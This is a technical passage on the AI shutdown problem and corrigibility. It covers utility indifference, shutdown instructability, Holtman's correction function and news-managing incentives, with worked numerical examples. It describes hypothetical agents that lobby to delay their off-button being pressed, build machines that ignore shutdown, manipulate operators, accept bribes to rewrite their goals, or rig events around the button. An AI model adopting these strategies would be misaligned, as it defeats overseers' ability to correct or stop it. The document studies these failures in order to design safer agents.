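Soares and colleagues ask what the agent has an incentive to do. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt instead define what it must do, and they include the person's utility, with zero as the neutral level. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the system, including its subagents, has shut down. An agent that tries to stop while its machines keep running has therefore not shut down.

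Their central definition, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The agent is obedient if a shutdown request would always lead to shutdown, even in situations where nobody makes one. In symbols this is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request, S = 0 is a completed shutdown, and "do" means imposing the request from outside. The agent ensures vigilance if the person always requests shutdown when the information they have implies that stopping the agent is better in expectation than letting it proceed. It is cautious if shutting down would give the person an expected utility of at least zero.

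Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. If it opens a new window when the user asks it to stop, it is disobedient. If it manipulates the user into not asking, it fails to ensure vigilance. The requirement of caution addresses an agent that makes itself so indispensable that a sensible user would never turn it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that any agent that meets all three requirements gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. When stopping is better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that shutting down is worth at least zero. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a test of control, which requires that the person would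 still do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down if the person's values and requests changed in any way that did not make the person less vigilant.

The definition still permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect was good enough that a vigilant person would let it continue. An intention-based definition might exclude this, but Carey and Everitt prefer one based on behaviour because people can test it without looking inside the agent.

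### What indifference guarantees under these definitions

Carey and Everitt cite earlier proofs that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the instruction as a means to its own ends. They then prove that an indifferent agent with a suitable U_S is shutdown instructable in a weaker sense, in which it need only obey requests that have some chance of occurring. The proof needs four assumptions:

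1. Every first action that is best under U_N, given no press, leaves the person vigilant.
2. After every such action, the agent can still obey.
3. Both a request and the absence of one are always possible.
4. Shutting down never makes the person worse off than neutral, on average.

The construction machine example violates the second assumption. The best first action under U_N is to write the software that ignores the button, after which the agent can't shut everything down. So the theorem guarantees obedience only where pursuing U_N happens to leave obedience possible.

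Causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor described in 2016, needs much less. It adds the agent's U_N with the button set to "not pressed" and its U_S with the button set to "pressed", regardless of the real probability of a press. The obedient software then scores 10 + 1 = 11 and the disobedient software 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99, so the agent writes the obedient software. Carey and Everitt prove that this agent is fully shutdown instructable if some obedient policy exists and if its best policies are cautious and ensure vigilance.

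Neither design ensures vigilance, meaning that the person asks for shutdown when they want it. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which a person wants the agent to shut down half the time, and would say so accurately if left alone. The agent can manipulate the person, which raises its own score and sometimes stops the person from asking. Both the indifferent agent and the causally indifferent agent do this. They obey every request they receive, yet the person's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the agent down. Both agents manipulate the person to raise their score, and the damage to the shutdown arrangement is a side effect, as it is with the agent that takes the copper.

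Carey and Everitt instead propose an algorithm that maximises any given reward function with obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm produces one that is shutdown-instructable by definition. The hard part is computing the constraints, because vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt admit that designers who had that function could just build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as keeping the person informed by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or encouraging caution by penalising large and irreversible effects.

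### How much upkeep is enough

In a footnote, Soares and colleagues reject the obvious response to the construction machines, which is to make the agent preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else. Such an agent might spend significant resources repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down. Some more recent work does not take up the question. Thorstad, for instance, places the repair and preservation of safety measures outside the scope of his 2026 paper.

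Only an agent that puts shutdown above every other consideration never stops checking its shutdown mechanism, because another check always lowers the risk of a fault a little. Suppose instead that an agent weighs the two cases as the causally indifferent one does, and that its mechanism has a 1% chance of being faulty. A successful shutdown scores 1 and a failed one −1,000. Each check lowers U_N by 0.01 and halves the chance of a fault. The first check is worth about 5 units, the ninth about 0.02, and the tenth slightly less than 0.01, so the agent stops after nine. If a failure scores −1,000,000, it stops after nineteen.

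A finite penalty therefore avoids the problem, but the designers have to decide how bad a failed shutdown is compared with lost work. The compensation term was attractive partly because it spared them from comparing U_N with U_S.

The hard constraints in Carey and Everitt's algorithm require obedience with a probability of exactly 1. If no number of checks can make the mechanism certain to work, no policy qualifies and the guarantee is empty. Designers could settle for 99.9%, which the agent in the example would reach after four checks. But Carey and Everitt chose the strict requirement because anything weaker allows situations in which the person is harmed by an agent that did not stop.

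## Holtman's correction function and its proofs

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman keeps the compensation term but changes the model of the agent. Soares and colleagues (2015) put the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman calls such a model Platonic and thinks it partly explains why they found that an indifferent agent neglects its shutdown behaviour, since an agent that can't lose its utility function has no reason to protect it. Holtman's agent can lose or rewrite its utility function. He claims that it therefore protects the key parts of its safety layer, and that it meets all five of the 2015 paper's conditions plus a sixth of his own.

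### An agent that can change its own goals

In Holtman's model, a reward function scores what happens in each time step. The agent's utility is the sum of these scores, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before it (γ is 0.9 in all his simulations). A reward function R_N replaces the normal utility U_N, and R_S replaces the shutdown utility U_S. The reward function the agent acts on is part of its program, so the agent, a person or an accident could change it.

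This means that two reward functions can matter at once: one that scores the future, and one that sits in the program and decides what the agent does. Write V(*r*; *s*, *x*) for the total that *r* gives to the future of an agent whose program contains *s*, where *x* is everything else in the world. Holtman's value equation is then

V(*r*; *s*, *x*) = Σ *p* × [*r*(step) + γ × V(*r*; *s*′, *x*′)].

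The sum covers every situation (*s*′, *x*′) that could follow from the action an agent with *s* takes in *x*, and *p* is the probability of each. The scoring function *r* stays the same throughout the calculation, while the function in the program may change from *s* to *s*′. An agent considering an edit to its program therefore judges the result by the function it has before the edit. Everitt and colleagues had already proved in 2016 that such agents have an incentive to keep their later reward functions equivalent to the present one.

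### The car factory

Holtman built a simulator to test candidate designs while working on the proofs. It calculates the best plan exhaustively, so the simulated agent knows everything about its small world and makes no mistakes.

The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step, it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby the public to press a "stop petrol car production" button earlier or later. A petrol car scores 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car always scores 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after step 6. Its lobbying power is how many steps one round of lobbying moves the press.

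Without any compensation, the agent lobbies for delay at every level of power above zero that Holtman tried, including these five:

| Lobbying power | Rounds of lobbying | When people press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | after step 7 |
| 0.5 | 11 | after step 12 |
| 1 | 19 | after step 25, the last |
| 2 | 10 | never |
| 5 | 4 | never |

The agent gives up one petrol car for each round. It gives up the most cars when its influence is moderate, while a very persuasive agent gives up only four to prevent the button press altogether.

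Holtman then tries to remove the incentive by changing the score of an electric car after the press, with lobbying power at 0.6. The agent still lobbies for delay at a score of 1.5, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. Of the seven scores he tried, only a score of 2 stops the lobbying, because it makes an electric car after the press worth exactly as much as a petrol car before it. Choosing this score is the same problem as choosing the fixed score *c* for shutting down, and Holtman follows Armstrong in having the agent calculate the balancing value itself when the press comes.

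### The correction function

The full reward function has three cases:

R equals R_N + *g* while nobody has pressed the button, R_S + *f* in the step right after the press, and R_S in every later step.

Here *g* is a slot for an extra penalty, which Holtman leaves at zero to begin with. For *f*, he uses

*f*_c(*x*) = V(R_N; R_N, *x*) − V(R_S; R_S, *x*),

where R_N includes *g* if there is one. V(R_N; R_N, *x*) is what the world at the moment of the press would be worth, by R_N, to an agent that went on pursuing R_N. V(R_S; R_S, *x*) is what the same world would be worth, by R_S, to an agent that pursued R_S. With the earlier scores of 10 for carrying on and 6 for shutting down, *f*_c is 4, the same as the 2015 term. In the factory, the corrected agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the press and builds electric cars from then on. It does not lobby at any of the five levels of power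 in the table.

So far this is the balance that Soares and colleagues struck. But their *f* is calculated from the agent's point of view before the press and is conditional on there being no press, so it is undefined when a press is certain. This happens routinely in the factory, where the agent can predict the exact step of the press. When Holtman had the simulator replace the undefined value with zero, the agent lobbied for delay much as it does with no compensation. He adds that no other constant would restore the balance.

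He also tried the 2015 term without its conditions, as E[U_N; *a*₁] − E[U_S; *a*₁]. The agent then did not influence the button press when its lobbying power was low, but at a power of 5 it brought the press forward to the end of the first step. The term still includes the step before the press, and 9 petrol cars built in that step are worth 18 by R_N and −18 by R_S. The difference is a bonus of 36, which the agent wants early because of discounting. *f*_c avoids both faults because it has no condition that could fail and counts only what happens after the press.

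Its starting point also changes how the agent bets. Holtman lets the agent take a gamble that produces 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses, with a mechanical arm that takes no resources to build and presses the button after a loss. The agent with the 2015 term takes the gamble at every chance of winning he tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent with *f*_c refuses it when the chance is below a half, because its compensation is based on the world after the loss and doesn't make up for the missing cars. At exactly a half it is indifferent, and above that it gambles, although this may lead to a press. Holtman counts gambling in that case as a failure of the ban on causing a press. He expects the failure to disappear if the agent can place the same bet without the arm and building the arm takes some resources.

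### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves counterparts of Theorems 3 and 5 for his many-step model. After a press, the agent takes the same actions as an agent that has only R_S, and until then it takes the same actions as an agent that has only R_N. At the moment of a press, the two R_S values cancel as before, leaving V(R_N; R_N, *x*). When planning ahead, the agent therefore values every possible press as if it would carry on under R_N, so it makes the same calculation as an R_N agent. As a side effect, the agent may invest in things it will never use. If it gets the chance in step 6 to stop production and build a better petrol line, it does so, though it knows that the press comes next.

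The proofs rest on three assumptions:

1. An agent with R, R_N or R_S always takes an action that leaves its reward function intact.
2. A reward function gives the same score whichever of the three functions is in the agent's program.
3. The rest of the world responds in the same way whichever of the three is in the program.

Holtman says that his results hold in a large set of "non-hostile universes", which he illustrates but does not define. In effect, a universe is non-hostile if it satisfies assumption 1, so that nothing can overpower the agent's defence of its reward function and nobody makes it an offer worth accepting to give that function up. In one of his hostile universes, an Unstoppable Weasel chews through the wiring of the agent's computer and scrambles the function, so no design can be corrigible there.

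The two equivalences establish only two of the five conditions, that the agent shuts down on command and otherwise maximises U_N. For the rest, Holtman relies on further arguments, simulations and advice to engineers. For example, whether the agent avoids causing or preventing a press depends on how tampering affects car production. The corrected agent leaves the button alone if disabling or pressing it reduces that step's production by 1%, but will disable or press it if doing so raises production by 1%.

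Holtman's remedy is to make tampering difficult. In one of his designs, an operations centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to go on using R_N, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead adds a separate term to the utility function for preserving access to the switch, and weights it strictly above the task reward.

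### Which parts the agent protects

Holtman responds to the neglect of the button by proving that the agent has an incentive to preserve R_S inside its own program, as long as there is some chance of a press. Suppose the agent edits its program so that it carries on working after a press, which scores −1,000 by R_S. *f*_c still subtracts the 6 that an agent with an intact R_S would have earned, so a press is now worth −1,000 + 10 − 6 = −996 instead of 10. If the chance of a press is one in a hundred, the edit lowers the agent's expected utility by about 10 units. Under the 2015 term, the compensation would have grown to cover the whole loss.

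The simulation results are consistent with this. The agent is indifferent to raising the score of a petrol car after the button press from −2 to 0.5, because it would still build electric cars. It refuses to raise the score to 1, which would make petrol cars as attractive as electric ones.

This protection covers only the agent's program. Suppose the agent leaves R_S alone but builds machines that ignore the button, so that even with R_S intact it could get only −1,000 after a press. Then *f*_c compensates the agent for the whole loss, as the 2015 term did with the construction machines in Theorem 6. The Platonic model explains why the 2015 agent would not protect its own program, but not why the agent builds machines that don't stop.

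Holtman's simulations show the same gap. In one, the equipment for electric cars will break down permanently in step 10 unless the agent spends one car's worth of work on it in step 3. The agent with *f*_c skips this work, accepts the press after step 6, builds electric cars for three steps and then does nothing for the rest of the factory's life.

To fill the gap, Holtman replaces the term he had left at zero with a penalty, *g*_c. In any step before the press, the agent loses 10,000 if V(R_S; R_S, *x*) is below 5, meaning that an agent pursuing R_S could no longer achieve a minimum utility. With this penalty, the agent does the maintenance. The penalty gives the agent no new reason to lobby, because the penalty is part of R_N and so also counts in the imagined future from which *f*_c is calculated. Holtman adds a sixth condition, that the agent maintain the sensors and actuators it needs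 for a minimally successful shutdown.

He then offers the agent a second petrol line, run by a subagent (a separate system that the agent builds). The line comes in two versions that cost the same, one that stops when the main agent signals it and one that never stops. With *f*_c alone, the agent is indifferent between them. Adding *g*_c makes it build the one that can stop. Holtman also tried cutting the compensation to 90% of *f*_c instead of adding *g*_c. That agent also builds the stoppable line, but it lobbies a little.

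Commenters on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post about a different design, argued about this experiment. One critic, who had spent about an hour on Holtman's paper, wrote that it "basically doesn't work", because an agent that acts like an R_N maximiser until the button is pressed has no reason to build successors that shut down. The critic also suspected an error in the proof about R_S. Another commenter replied that the agent in the simulation is merely indifferent, and that *g*_c settles the matter.

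The critic seems to be wrong about the proof, which concerns edits to the agent's own program, because *f*_c does not refund the loss from those edits. The critic has a stronger case about separate machines. Holtman's agent is indifferent between the two lines only because the stoppable one waits for a signal from the main agent, which never sends it in the imagined future where it keeps pursuing R_N. Suppose instead that the agent can build a machine that monitors the button directly, makes one petrol car per step, and switches to electric cars after the press. Without discounting, this machine earns 6 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 31 by R_N over the 25 steps. A machine that ignores the button earns 25 × 2 = 50, so the agent with *f*_c prefers it.

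*g*_c would rule out some of these machines but not all. An unstoppable line that makes 10 petrol cars per step does 20 units of damage as measured by R_S, while the main factory can earn only 10 per step from electric cars. The total is negative, which is below the threshold of 5 and triggers the penalty. An unstoppable line that makes 2 petrol cars per step does 4 units of damage, which leaves a total of 6, so the agent can build it without incurring the penalty. The critic complained more generally that Holtman adds a patch for each new failure he finds, and the paper's defender conceded that patches with fixed constants are unsatisfying.

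Neither version of the agent has a reason to care about subagents that work on part of the task. R_S counts finished cars, so a plant that makes only petrol engines does no damage by that measure. Holtman acknowledges this but expects that advanced agents will prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, since their own subgoals may change. That is a guess about what the agent will find convenient, and in the construction example the unstoppable software is more convenient.

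### Bribes, sabotage and trained systems

A large enough bribe will make the agent change its reward function. In another hostile universe, a Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it replaces *f*_c with zero. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies against the button press. When Holtman deducts 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe has to rise to 5,006 cars. With a large deduction, though, the agent might divert a lot of resources to guarding itself against giant meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter its function, even if the threat was not very credible.

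Holtman leaves open how the agent would behave once an attack had succeeded. An agent that foresees the Cat's offer sometimes lobbies in advance so that its altered successor will score as high as possible on the original function. He finds this encouraging, but does not know whether it leads to the safest kind of failure or whether a clever attacker could exploit it. His proofs can't settle these questions because they require the corrected agent to act exactly like the R_N or R_S agent, and he knew of no established way to reason about agents that match those only approximately.

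Another failure appears when assumption 3 does not hold. Suppose the agent can build a device that slows electric car production if it detects R_S in the agent's program. The device never goes off in reality, because the program contains the combined function R, but it goes off in the calculation of V(R_S; R_S, *x*), which *f*_c subtracts. If the device reduces that value from 6 to 1, a press is worth 6 + 10 − 1 = 15. In the simulation, the agent builds the device and then lobbies for an early press. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. He found it because he could not complete his proof without assumption 3. His improved correction function imagines agents that still carry R in their programs but act on R_N or R_S, so checking the program can't distinguish them from the real agent. The proofs for this version need only the assumption that the agent preserves its reward function.

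*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) shows, with a second version of the factory, that an agent can meet all six conditions and still lobby. In this version, if the agent goes on building petrol cars after people have told it to stop, they break the petrol equipment, normally three steps later. This never happens to the real agent, because it obeys, but it does happen in the imagined future used to calculate the compensation. As a result, a button press is worth less to the agent than no press. With a lobbying power of 0.4, the agent lobbies four times and delays the press from step 6 to step 8. It lobbies at every power tested from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 1 and above, where it could hold off the attack in the imagined future.

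A practical objection came up in the forum discussion under Holtman's announcement of the 2019 paper. The paper assumes that designers can choose the utility function exactly, but training a machine-learning system does not reliably produce the function its designers had in mind. One commenter thought a trained model might be too opaque for anyone to add the layer afterwards, and that it could act dangerously before they did. Holtman replied that an agent with the layer has an incentive to keep it. He preferred to add it to the finished system, and said this is easy for the agents in papers on corrigibility, but he didn't know whether or how anyone could do this for a neural network.

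## Managing the news: tying the button to bad outcomes

The mechanical arm in Holtman's gambling test comes from an example that Soares and colleagues used against their own design. By Theorem 4, an agent with the 2015 compensation term considers only the average of U_N over the cases where the button isn't pressed, so it can gain by arranging which cases end in a press.

### The coin and the arm

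The agent is about to see a coin toss that is worth 10 units of U_N on heads and nothing on tails. It can watch, or it can first build an arm that will press the button on tails. If it watches, nobody presses the button and the average U_N is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The average over the unpressed cases is then 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The agent knows that the coin is no more likely to land heads than before. It gains from the compensation, which makes a press after tails worth 10 once the arm is in place, while tails without a press is worth 0. The agent would give up to 5 units for the arm, although its programmers get only an agent that switches itself off half the time. Theorems 1 and 2 do not cover this manipulation, because they concern actions that lower U_N in the unpressed cases, and the arm raises it.

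The same calculation works at any odds. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 unit and pays 1,000,000 one time in ten million. Its average return is a tenth of a unit, so an ordinary U_N-maximiser would not buy it. But if the agent also builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, the ticket wins whenever the button is not pressed, and the purchase is worth 999,999 by the agent's measure. The agent buys the ticket and almost certainly shuts itself down. Yudkowsky's wiki article *Utility indifference* calls such a button an "improbability drive", because the agent behaves as though it could make unlikely events happen by promising to press the button if they don't.

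Armstrong's 2010 construction blocks this trade only if the AI cannot influence the chance event X. If the AI could make X come out as 0 only when its ticket won, it would again value the ticket as if it were certain to win.

### Removing the press that follows good news

Suppose somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, so the average over unpressed cases is 0. Removing the arm raises that average to 5, so the agent removes it, which breaks the ban on preventing a press.

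A person can serve the same role as this arm. Imagine a paperclip agent with an even chance of getting control of a steel mill. It expects 100 units of U_N with the mill and 10 without it. If it gets the mill, its alarmed operators will press the button nine times in ten. If it doesn't, they will leave it running. The average U_N over the cases where the button isn't pressed is then about 18. If the agent can persuade the operators to stop worrying about steel mills, that average rises to 55, so it would give up almost 37 units to change their minds.

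Soares and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after very good news has an incentive to modify them. The news is good according to U_N, which the programmers don't fully trust. If U_N is badly wrong, its best outcomes may be the ones that people most need to stop, and the agent has the most to gain by talking them out of shutting it down. The safety theorem for indifferent agents in *Human Control* assumes that the best policies under U_N leave the person vigilant, but this agent's best policy does not.

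An agent that can't reach its button can get other people to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that it may commit itself in advance to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that the programmers shut it down. In the coin example, it could set a machine to wreck the laboratory if the coin lands tails. If the programmers always respond by pressing the button, the plan is worth 10. The damage doesn't count against the plan under U_N, because it happens only in cases that end in a press. Adding a penalty for wrecked laboratories to U_S would not help, because the compensation term would grow by the same amount, as it did for the construction machines.

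### Weighing the two cases in fixed proportions

The failure does not depend on the compensation term. Yudkowsky's article also considers an agent that gives the pressed and unpressed cases fixed weights, whatever their real probabilities. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; *a*] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; *a*].

The real probability of a press doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability. Nothing cancels U_S either, so in the construction example this agent writes the obedient software, as the causally indifferent agent does.

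Now suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid strikes. Every strike then falls among the pressed cases, which have a weight of 0.25, so the agent acts as though it had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%. If a strike scores −1,000 under both utility functions and a miss scores 0, the commitment raises the agent's total from −990 to −250. If U_S is 0 whether or not the asteroid strikes, the total rises from −742.5 to 0. In both versions the real chance of a strike is still 99%, and the agent has used effort on the button that it might have used to deflect the asteroid.

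If the agent ties a lottery ticket to the button in the same way, the ticket appears to have a 75% chance of winning. With the 2015 compensation it appears certain to win, so the fixed weights limit the effect. Taylor's causal indifference also uses fixed weights, but it treats the button's state as set from outside, and this repair belongs with the other kinds of counterfactual.

### How this differs from wanting to be shut down

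An agent whose designers set the score for shutting down too high also causes button presses, and may also do damage to cause one, but its motive and the remedy are different. The table compares the two agents on the coin toss. The first has the 2015 compensation term, and the second has no compensation and gets a score of 12 for shutting down.

| What presses the button | Chance of a press | Value to the compensated agent | Value to the agent that scores 12 for shutdown |
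|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A device unconnected to the coin | 50% | 5 | 8.5 |
| A device unconnected to the coin | 99% | 5 | 11.93 |
| An arm, after tails | 50% | 10 | 11 |
| An arm, after heads | 50% | 0 | 6 |

The uncompensated agent, which scores 12 for shutdown, wants the button pressed even after heads. The compensated agent is indifferent to a press that is independent of the coin, however likely that press is. It wants a press only where the press removes a bad result from its average. Lowering the shutdown score would remove the uncompensated agent's motive but make no difference to the compensated agent.

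The asteroid example in *Utility indifference* shows the same contrast. An agent with the simple, uncompensated combination of U_N and U_S might also press its button as the asteroid approached, because a strike is very bad under U_N and less bad under U_S. Pressing the button would switch it to the utility function under which its prospects look better. The agent with fixed weights can't do that, so it tries to make the strike coincide with a button press instead.

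### The comparison with evidential decision theory

Soares and colleagues find this behaviour reminiscent of evidential decision theory, under which an agent judges an action by how things would probably turn out given that the agent took it. In a standard objection to the theory, smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. An evidential agent that would enjoy smoking may still abstain, because abstaining would be good news about its genes, even though it wouldn't change them. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis criticised this as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

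The two cases are only partly alike, because abstaining does nothing for the smoker, whereas the arm does press the button and the agent's utility function does award 10 for a press after tails. The agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. It will build the arm even if its designers have it work out probabilities from what each action would cause, rather than treat its actions as evidence. The agent relies on evidence afterwards, when it looks only at the cases without a press, because once the arm is in place, an unpressed button is evidence that the coin landed heads.

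Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, makes a similar point about a more recent design. He proposes training agents to have no preference between shutdowns at different times. Under some further conditions, such an agent evaluates its options separately for each possible time of shutdown and ignores how likely each time is. Thornley concedes that it can manage the news even if it follows causal decision theory, which judges actions by their effects. To remove the problem, designers therefore have to change how the agent models the button not being pressed, because choosing a causal theory for its actions isn't enough.

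### When an agent would have the opportunity

The three-step model makes managing the news easy because the agent learns the result of the toss and the state of the button at the same moment. Over a longer task, the order of events matters. Suppose the agent sees tails and recalculates its compensation before anything presses the button. It now expects 0 without a press, so a press is also worth 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm. If the compensation has a separate value for every partial history, as Soares and colleagues suggest, the agent profits only when the press responds to the news before the agent has taken the news into account. Holtman's agent with *f*_c turns down bad bets for the same reason.

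This still leaves a common situation in which the agent does not have to build anything. Suppose a trading agent can make a safe trade that earns 3, or a risky one that earns 10 with a 20% chance and otherwise loses 10. The risky trade loses 6 on average. The operators see the results before the agent does, and they press the button after 90% of losses but never after a gain. Out of 100 risky trades, the unpressed cases would include 20 gains and 8 losses on average. The average result in those cases is a gain of about 4.3, so the agent takes the risky trade. The operators are shutting down a system because it performs badly, which is an ordinary reason to have a button, but this has the same effect as the arm.

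Where people's habits don't help, the agent has to set things up beforehand. Thornley argues that this makes the problem manageable for his design, because once the news has arrived, his agent has no reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down. It must therefore bind itself in advance or build a machine that will act for it.

In his example, an agent will have earned its user $2 by the end of the second step, and a coin toss decides whether it can earn another $3 at the third. If it can, people will probably shut it down first, but the agent can build a robot that will resist the shutdown in that case. Among the outcomes in which the agent lasts to the end, average earnings are $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it. Outcomes with an earlier shutdown are worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. With equal weight on the two shutdown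 times, it would pay at most about 42 cents.

Thornley also expects such an agent to act openly. In a variant of the example, it can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. It chooses the cheaper, open method, so people can notice and shut it down. If it finds a method that is both cheap and secret, he thinks it will probably just commit itself to shutting down immediately unless it gets the very best news, which he considers fairly harmless.

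The argument about openness also applies to the 2015 agent, which wouldn't give anything up to hide its arm if discovery only made a press more likely. The argument about how much an agent would give up is weaker, because the agent with the lottery ticket would sacrifice almost a million units for its device. Also, an agent can shut itself down harmlessly only if it can reach its button, and one that can't may have to damage something instead.

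A related effect can arise without a coin, because an agent can learn about itself from surviving. Thornley describes an agent that makes paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown and people leave it running anyway, it expects to make 2 clips in the next step. If it resists and is still running, it takes this as evidence that it is powerful and expects to make 10. It is designed to ignore how likely it is to survive, but not what it would learn from surviving, so it may resist. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, that effort raises its chance of still running from 10% to 10.01%. He expects the effect to fade as the agent learns how powerful it is.

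## Evidential, causal and policy counterfactuals

An agent with the 2015 compensation term manages the news because of how the design selects the worlds without a press. In the steel mill example, alarmed operators press the button after the agent gets control of the mill. "What would have happened without the press" could mean a day on which nothing alarmed them, the same day with the same alarmed operators but a button that jams, or the day they would have had if the agent had behaved in some standard way. Each answer gives U_N a different value, and so gives the agent different incentives.

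### Conditioning on no press

The 2015 term, E[U_N | no press; *a*₁], has the first meaning, since it includes whatever usually goes with an unpressed button. In the forum post *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong calls this an evidential counterfactual, a name he applies to any design in which the agent acts as if the probability of a press were fixed, while its actions can still change which other events accompany a press. The 2015 design and the fixed weights of 0.25 and 0.75 both fit that description and reward managing the news.

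### A signal that sometimes fails

Armstrong's own starting point was the chance event of his 2010 construction. For a shutdown button, this could be a fault in the wire that stops the signal one time in a hundred, at random. The agent switches to U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal arrives. The compensation then compares the two possible results of a press:

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | press, signal fails; *a*] − E[U_S | press, signal arrives; *a*].

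If the signal fails, the agent keeps U_N and expects E[U_N | press, signal fails; *a*]. If the signal arrives, it gets U_S plus *f*(*a*), and the two U_S terms cancel, which leaves the same amount. A press is therefore worth E[U_N | press, signal fails; *a*] in either case, and the total is

E[*U*; *a*] = P(no press; *a*) × E[U_N | no press; *a*] + P(press; *a*) × E[U_N | press, signal fails; *a*].

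This is what a U_N-maximiser would calculate if it thought that every press would fail. With a 40% chance of a press, the agent acts on these probabilities:

| What happens | True probability | Probability the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Somebody presses and the signal fails | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Somebody presses and the signal arrives | 0.396 | 0 |

The agent uses the true chance of a press, whereas in the 2015 design it acts as though that chance were zero. This removes the benefit of the arm. If the arm presses the button on tails and the signal fails, the coin still shows tails and the agent gets nothing, so the toss is worth 5 with or without the arm. As in the 2010 version, this holds only if the agent can't influence the chance event. The design also doesn't solve the problem of the construction machines, because U_S still cancels.

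The main objection is that the design compares a successful press with a failed one, when it ought to compare a press with no press. Armstrong credits Yudkowsky and Taylor with making this clear to him. Operators who have pressed a button that failed do not behave like operators who never wanted to press it. In the steel mill example, if the operators give up after a failed press, the agent gets 100 with the mill and 10 without it, for an average of 55, and has no reason to calm them down. But if they cut the power when the button fails, and the agent ends up with only 20, the mill is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, and the average falls to 19. The agent would then give up almost 36 units to persuade the operators not to worry about steel mills, nearly as much as under the 2015 design.

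### Setting the button from outside

Taylor examines a purer version of the idea in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. A hidden three-sided die determines how the button behaves. With a very small probability ε, an invisible mechanism holds the button up, whatever people do. With the same probability ε, the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button responds to force normally. The agent can see the button but not the die. It gets *q* × U_N if the mechanism holds the button up, (1 − *q*) × U_S if the mechanism pushes it down, and nothing otherwise.

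The die simulates causal indifference, in which the agent judges its plans by a causal counterfactual, do(press) or do(no press), which cuts the button off from its usual causes. The agent gains nothing by pressing the button or guarding it, because its efforts make no difference in the only cases it cares about. Until the button can go down, the agent works towards a weighted average of U_N and U_S. Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button was pressed, since it will then know which goal to pursue.

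But the agent still has to deal with people who tried to press the button and failed. In Taylor's example, they turn to bombs when the button won't go down, which reduces U_N. The agent therefore prefers plans that prevent this, for instance by psychologically manipulating people. Telling people not to use bombs would remove the agent's motive to manipulate them, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. Armstrong's *Translation "counterfactual"* explains the mismatch more generally. A person pressing the button and a random event forcing it down are different events, and the rewards that follow them will generally differ.

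The agent also ignores signs that a press is coming. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which independently reinvents the design, describes an agent that ignores a human hand moving towards the button, but switches itself off when it sees that the button is down. The agent makes no serious effort to press the button itself, but if somebody leaves the button on the floor, it won't avoid standing on it.

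### Choosing a stable action

Designers still have to pick the weight *q*. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, and Taylor proposed that it should match the agent's own behaviour, so that the agent assumes the probability of a press that its chosen action actually produces. Yudkowsky's wiki article *Utility indifference* first tries this with ordinary conditioning, to show why the full proposal has to be more complicated. The agent looks for an action *a*₀ that comes out best when it scores every action *a* by

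P(no press; *a*₀) × E[U_N | no press; *a*] + P(press; *a*₀) × E[U_S | press; *a*].

The asteroid example shows how this can fail. The chance of a strike is again 99%, and a strike scores −1,000 under both utility functions. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, commit to pressing it only if the asteroid strikes, or commit to pressing it only if the asteroid misses.

- If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, pressing on a strike scores −100 and pressing on a miss scores −900. It chooses to press on a strike, which makes the real chance of a press 99%.
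- If it assumes 99%, pressing on a strike scores −990 and pressing on a miss scores −10. It switches, and the real chance of a press becomes 1%.
- If it assumes 1%, pressing on a strike is best again, and the real chance goes back to 99%.

Leaving the button alone isn't stable either. The chance of a press would then be zero, and at that probability the plan to press if the asteroid strikes scores 0, while leaving the button alone scores −990. Tossing a coin between the two commitments doesn't help either. The asteroid would then be 99% likely to strike whether or not the agent had pressed, so the coin toss would score −990 at any assumed probability of a press.

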